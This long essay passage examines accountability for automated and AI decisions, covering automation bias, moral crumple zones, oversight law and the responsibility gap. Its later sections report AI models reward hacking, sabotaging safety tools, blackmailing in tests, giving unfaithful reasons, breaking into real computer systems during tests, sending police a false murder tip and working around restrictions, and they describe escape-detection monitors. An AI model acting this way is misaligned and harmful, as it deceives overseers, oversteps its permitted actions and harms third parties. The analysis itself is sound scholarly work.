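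Observers do seem to treat people and machines differently when both make mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) described imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one. If both had, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. This is bad news for human approvers, because a wrong decision they approve usually involves two mistakes, the system's and their own.

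An approver who wrongly overrules a system may be more likely to be held liable than someone who makes the same mistake without one. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56 percent sided with the patient, compared with 73 percent when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. Telling jurors how often the system raised false alarms lowered the second figure to 49 percent. The mock jurors answered alone online, whereas real juries hear both sides and deliberate.

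Even an approver with time, information and authority may go along with a system because disagreeing would be hard to defend later. Albright's bail judges had a similar incentive, since a recommendation also changed the consequences they faced for a mistake. Training approvers to distrust the system doesn't remove that incentive. A hospital or agency could instead record how often the system is wrong when staff overrule it, and show that figure to anyone who later judges the decision.

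### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the people behind it. Its main examples are accidents with automated equipment where someone was nominally in charge but had limited control.

In March 1979 a stuck valve drained cooling water from a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor. Operators concluded from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error and gave less attention to the control room's design, or to the managers who had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about the pipe trouble that started the accident.

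Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its automation handed control back to the pilots. Ice had blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the sensor readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake by lowering the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died within about four and a half minutes of the sensors freezing. Elish points out that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring systems like this one, so they had little practice flying by hand. American regulations still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though control has moved to the computer.

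She expected self-driving cars to create the same problem. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down, and the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators then found that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years of probation.

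The operator was partly to blame, because investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. But she was the only one prosecuted, even though Uber had created a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself and, a few months earlier, had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and because the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation had traced the fault.

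Those conditions help explain why the moral crumple zone is less common in the older procedures than her article might suggest. Most officials who signed Dutch benefit decisions, for example, are unknown to the public. Files moved slowly through their offices, and the harm came to light years later, when no single person was in control. Lois Wickline's doctors came closer to being crumple zones, since the court left responsibility for her discharge with them. The risk of becoming one is greater when an approver acts alone, the harm is immediate and there is video.

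### The case against oversight policies

If approvers often miss mistakes, a law that requires an approver may do harm by making people feel safer than they are. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds three kinds. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that staff remain free to depart from the machine's advice. A smaller number require meaningful human involvement, for example by people with the training and authority to intervene.

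An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by adding a signature and the second by writing a sentence in a manual. The third requires more, but Green argues that people mostly can't do it, because they are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad and often make the result worse when they overrule it. He concludes that these policies help doubtful algorithms get approved, because officials can answer objections by saying that a human makes the final decision. If the algorithm then goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to be in control. The same objection applies to the clinician-decision laws for health insurance.

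He would restrict the use of algorithms rather than leave decisions to machines. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that its particular form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better, on average, than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI. So an approver can improve the result if she is better at the task than the system, but she is least useful as a check on a system that is better than she is.

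There is also field evidence that staff can catch a system's mistakes. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong, and nobody had told the workers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had independent information, because they had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records. Green's critics can fairly say that experiments with laboratory volunteers, who see a few numbers on a screen, understate what experienced staff can do.

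The risk of being publicly corrected by a machine made tennis umpires more careful, but it also changed which mistakes they made. From 2006, players at big tournaments could challenge a line call and have a camera system called Hawk-Eye settle it in front of the crowd. Almog and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* that umpires then made fewer mistakes overall. But umpires also became more willing to call close balls in, so they more often let play continue after a ball had landed out. They shifted towards this error because a wrong call of "out" stops the point and is more embarrassing to have overturned.

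A parole board can't check its decisions the way cameras check line calls, because nothing can show what a prisoner it kept in custody would have done if released. Benefit debts are easier to check because payslips can show whether someone owes the money. An agency could check a random sample of approved decisions against such records and tell each approver how accurate her approvals were.

How much people rely on AI advice also depends on how the system presents it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before seeing the AI's answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the advice. Participants liked these designs less. The designs also take longer to use, so an office that buys software to save time has a reason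 to switch them off.

Older procedures reveal weaknesses in Green's remedy. America's data integrity boards were an institutional check, but they approved almost everything, and Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check against the advice of its Participation Council. The city stopped only after a trial on live applications, which is close to the evidence Green asks for. These cases suggest keeping his demand for evidence but having less confidence in the public review.

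### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act adopts the most demanding of Green's three approaches for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that affect policing, credit and welfare. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

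The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is therefore an explicit requirement, and time arguably counts as support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or protects an overseer whose manager thinks she refuses too often. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the Act generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately.

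Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since 20 hours of training didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from it. Laux and Ruschemeier find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act also divides the work of preventing it unevenly between the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. Suppliers have to make awareness possible, but the organisations using the systems decide how many cases each reviewer gets and what happens to those who fall behind.

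None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending law on 24 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A grace period also covers some systems already on the market before those dates.

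One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official European standard counts as complying with the matching part of the Act, so the standards will largely determine what effective oversight means in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management. The others are still in draft, so they could still require suppliers to test how many mistakes an overseer catches, using planted errors and a realistic caseload.

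## What learned systems add to the old problem

An official who doubted a score from Burgess's parole table could add up the points again, but someone reviewing a learned system's output usually can't check it that way. Still, many complaints about AI and responsibility predate learned systems.

### Four barriers from 1996

In 1996, when most software followed rules that people had written, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, restate her four barriers to accountability. One is Thompson's problem of many hands. Another is bugs, because if developers persuade people that software errors are unavoidable, nobody is held responsible for them. A third is blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor. The last is ownership without liability, which lets companies profit from software while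 denying responsibility for what it does. Palantir's reply about the data behind the Minab strike is a recent example.

Makers of learned systems often measure how many mistakes their systems make. This weakens the excuse about bugs, even though the excuse can seem stronger because everyone knows that these systems make mistakes. A company that advertises 95 percent accuracy expects about 5,000 mistakes in every 100,000 cases, so neither the company nor its customers can call those mistakes a surprise.

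Blaming the computer has become more tempting now that software writes like a person. Schmitz and Bryson argue that assigning responsibility to a computer can never work. Penalties influence people because people reliably dislike losing money, rank or freedom, but an operator can delete a program's memory or instruct it to behave differently. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that defence.

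### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias made the more radical claim that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, even if everyone behaves honestly.

Matthias starts from the principle that a person is responsible only for what she can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for what she does with the machine if it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This division fails when a machine changes its own rules while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's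 staff gave no wrong command. The manufacturer chose a suitable algorithm and installed it correctly, but the lift has since altered its own settings. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, since nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay, and that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap in responsibility.

Matthias also contrasts neural networks with systems built on written rules. Older expert systems stored their knowledge as explicit statements, which people could inspect at any time and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of many connections. People can test it from outside, but they can't look up what it contains or, as Matthias stresses, what it lacks. Robodebt and the Dutch risk model differ in roughly this way. Anyone could show by hand that Robodebt's averaging was wrong, but the ministry couldn't isolate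 the effect of nationality in the Dutch model.

Matthias's argument is weakest on how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. The lift's maker couldn't have predicted that particular delay. But Matthias says that errors are unavoidable in systems that learn by trial and error, so the maker could predict that the lift would sometimes strand somebody. Foreseeing that kind of failure is enough for responsibility by Thompson's standard. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

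His argument also fits many current systems less well than it fits the lift. A language model's weights normally stay fixed between releases, so an institution can test the version it will use, though not on every possible input.

Even if a gap in blame remains, institutions can assign the other kinds of responsibility in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes philosophers who would define responsibility by the duties of a role and object to treating it mainly as a matter of punishment or compensation. An agency can name an official who must explain a system's decisions and has the power to suspend it. Institutions can also require the agency to pay for the system's errors without proof of fault. None of these measures requires anyone to have predicted the particular output. Schmitz and Bryson add that officials can often check whether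 a system works without knowing how it works. If software marks where two documents disagree, a person can read both and see whether it is right.

This reply is largely convincing for institutions, but in some cases a victim who wants to know who did wrong still gets no answer. The reply also holds only if somebody notices the harm and can find out which system caused it.

### Behaviour nobody wrote down

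Rulebooks produce results that nobody intended, as the squirrels at Schiphol showed. But anyone who read the Dutch import rules with live animals in mind could have predicted the outcome, whereas nobody can predict what a language model will do by reading its weights.

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic. To study reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a training task without doing it properly, researchers trained an experimental model on coding tasks that the company had used in developing its Claude models. The model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, without being trained or instructed to. People had chosen the tasks and the scoring, so they had some responsibility for the result. It would have been hard for them to predict that cheating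 at coding would lead to sabotage, but later developers can't claim the same ignorance now that the paper is public.

Developers can often correct such behaviour after they find it. Earlier Claude models sometimes used blackmail in tests, which Anthropic traced to internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company says every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has passed that test perfectly. But a test covers only the conduct its designers thought of. In July 2026 Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false murder tip, a very different kind of conduct from blackmail.

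### Reasons that may not be the cause

A language model can give fluent reasons for almost any decision, but those reasons are also generated text and may not describe how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have the same fault to some degree. In 2025 Anthropic planted hints in questions and found that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model acknowledged the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time.

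A lender that uses a scorecard may pick unhelpful reasons for a refusal, but the applicant did lose points on the factors it names. If a language model writes the refusal letter, the reasons might have no connection with the score, and neither the applicant nor the clerk could tell from reading them. To find out, the lender would have to check each reason against the system that made the decision.

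People also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. A bail judge who writes "flight risk" may have decided on a vague impression. A developer can rerun a model on the same case with one fact changed, but no researcher can do that with the judge.

Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. To test whether the false instructions fully explained the attacks, researchers edited one transcript so that the setting looked less like a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 then recognised a higher risk of real harm but attacked anyway. The false instructions therefore probably don't explain everything, though the model may still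 have thought it was more likely to be in a simulation.

### One error in many offices

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good borrowers, and 10,000 good borrowers apply to all five. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse the same person is one in 100,000, so almost everyone gets a loan somewhere. If all five use the same model and the same cut-off, they refuse the same 1,000 people, who then can't borrow from any of them. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, and so is the total of 5,000 wrongful refusals. A regulator who audited the lenders one at a time would therefore miss the difference.

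Credit bureaus created a version of this problem long ago, because an error in a person's file reaches every lender who buys the report. General-purpose models extend the problem's reach, because the same model could help to screen applications for loans, jobs and benefits. Schmitz and Bryson note that a small number of companies supply these models. They also draw on research suggesting that a bureaucracy benefits from employing officials with different moral outlooks, who correct one another and sometimes question instructions. Using a single model in every office would reduce that variety.

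Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that their mistakes overlapped heavily. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The study measured answers to test questions, and nobody has yet shown how often shared mistakes lead to real applicants being rejected everywhere they apply.

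A shared error has the advantage that a single correction can repair it everywhere. If a thousand clerks have each misunderstood a rule, someone has to retrain all of them. But Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* warns that an error can spread through an organisation before anyone recognises it. The advantage therefore depends on someone comparing results across offices, and on being able to reopen past decisions.

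### Contracts that divide the work

One company may train a model, a second build it into a product, and a hospital or welfare office use that product. Schmitz and Bryson also include among those involved the people who supply data, buy the system and oversee it, often in several organisations. Contracts determine what each party owes the others, and software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer has paid. If an agency pays €200,000 a year for a claims system, its contract caps damages at one year's fees, and a fault costs claimants €5 million, the supplier owes the agency at most 4 percent of the loss. The claimants have no contract with the supplier, so they may have no claim against it unless the law gives them one.

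Contracts can also leave a check unassigned. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and one of its testing partners left the test environment connected to the internet. Both companies presumably wanted the environment isolated, and both had far more expertise than a typical welfare office. The Dutch benefits office and Deloitte had a similar problem in 2013, when Deloitte assumed that its client would assess the risk model's effects on privacy.

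Dividing work by contract is therefore old. The new difficulty is that the user may never possess the system. Many suppliers run the model on their own computers, hide its workings, and can change or withdraw it. Illinois prisons kept using Burgess's table long after it needed updating, but they always knew which table they had.

Schmitz and Bryson point out that an institution has to specify, buy and verify the capacity for oversight like any other feature. A useful contract would therefore list each check, such as confirming that the source data is current, and name one party that must carry it out. It would also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model and to keep the old version available for investigations.

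### The false tip in Philadelphia

In older procedures, a clerk prepared a letter, a supervisor signed it and someone posted it, so each handover was a chance to stop. An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions on a computer, can combine these steps into one. According to the Stanford article, a person may then see the result too late to intervene.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing, on a site where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information. At 11:27 p.m. the model submitted a tip. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes it: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model also asked the police to get in touch, but *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan,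 2026) reports that it left no name or contact details.

The model's instructions banned it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or submitting "anything destructive". They didn't rule out submitting forms. A person would probably recognise a false murder tip as destructive, but the model had to make that connection itself. In the die-roll experiments on dishonesty, specific bans also worked better than vague ones.

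The police site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. Officials haven't explained why, and a tip that included an invented phone number might have got through. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

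Anyone who sets a model to perform tasks on random live websites can foresee that it will sometimes submit a form it shouldn't. Matthias might still see a responsibility gap here, since nobody foresaw that the model would pose as a witness to a murder. But people at Anthropic wrote the instructions, chose live pages instead of copies and let the model submit forms without asking anyone. The company could have changed each of those decisions, and it later explained them in public. It bore few consequences beyond bad publicity. Responsibility was divided among several people, as often happens in organisations, but the company can identify who was responsible for each part.

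The tip wasn't the only such case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting around restrictions on data. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Stan relays a report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop.

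Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, so a person can take over in time. It might not have stopped the tip, because the model was supposed to be on the internet. A simpler rule would hold every form, message and payment until a person approved it. If an agent sent thousands of messages a day, reviewers would again have too little time, so an operator might apply the rule only to recipients such as police, courts, hospitals and banks.

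### Logs that somebody reads

Anthropic could reconstruct the model's exact words and instructions from the logs more than two months later. Few older procedures left such a complete record. The Medi-Cal doctor who reviewed Lois Wickline's case later couldn't recall why he had approved four more days in hospital instead of the eight her surgeon wanted.

But logs are useful only if somebody searches them, and a search can miss incidents. Anthropic first checked about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. The company discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts requested by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The overlooked set contained a fourth break-in from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

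Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Reviewing them by hand would have been impractical, because one person spending a minute on each would have needed more than 150,000 hours, or about 85 working years.

The search again found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four cases are a small test. A method that catches only half of all serious incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Using Claude to review Claude could also hide errors that both models share. The result depends, too, on what the search is for. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the Philadelphia tip, which it considers much less severe than the break-ins, though the police may disagree.

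### Running a case again

An investigator who has the original model and inputs can repeat a decision. Because a language model's answers vary, she should run the case many times. If the model recommends refusal in 60 of 100 runs, but in only 20 of 100 after she changes one fact, that fact affected the recommendation, whatever reasons the model gave. Nobody can rerun the decisions of the Belgrade target reviewers or Kentucky's judges in this way.

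The same method can reveal a cut-off that nobody wrote down. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to recommend investigations. A tester submits copies of one application, changing only the applicant's savings, which she raises by €500 each time. If the recommendation changes between €3,000 and €3,500, she has found the effective cut-off for that kind of applicant. She can repeat the test with other family types, and if the cut-off is €5,000 for couples but €3,000 for single parents, the office has to justify the difference or remove it. If the model produces an explicit score, the job is easier because the office can count how many past cases it would have flagged at any other cut-off.

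These tests show only how a model treats the cases somebody thought to try. Amsterdam's corrected model passed its tests on old applications before it failed on new ones.

Learned systems can also look for contradictions in an institution's own files, including notes in ordinary language that older matching programs couldn't use. In Minab, an analyst's note about the school was in a tool with no link to the target database. Software that read both could have flagged the conflict. As with computer matching, an employee would still need to verify the flag independently, and the agency could suspend its action until then.

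### What to keep and whom to show

Schmitz and Bryson warn that digital systems do not automatically produce the records accountability requires or protect them from later changes. An institution that wants to be able to repeat decisions and trace mistakes has to ask for both before it buys a system.

| What to keep | What an investigator could then establish |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, settings and instructions | Whether the system gives the same result again |
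| The person's records as they stood at the time | Whether the mistake was in the data or in the model |
| The score, the cut-off and the name of whoever last changed it | Who decided how many people to flag |
| What the approver opened, and for how long | Whether a person checked anything |
| Every form, message or payment an agent sent | Whom the operator must warn |

Agencies must keep the records for as long as the decision can hurt someone. An agency that can reclaim benefits it paid five years ago should keep the records for at least five years, plus the time an appeal takes. This reduces people's privacy, because the records would contain medical, financial and family details. The agency should restrict access to them and log who views them.

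People outside the institution need ways to check the system, because with only private logs the institution would be investigating itself. The affected person needs to see the data the system used about her and which changes would have altered the result. A court or regulator needs to be able to run its own tests on the original system, even if the supplier regards it as a trade secret. The public needs totals, such as how many people the system flagged, how often staff overruled it and how many decisions were later reversed.

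Agents should identify their operators when they act, because the people they affect may have no other way of tracing them. Anthropic's report didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police made the Philadelphia case public. After Anthropic briefed the White House, officials said AI companies must notify affected parties, but that duty starts only when a company discovers what its agent has done. If every form an agent submitted carried the operator's name and a contact address, the Philadelphia police could have asked about the tip in July.
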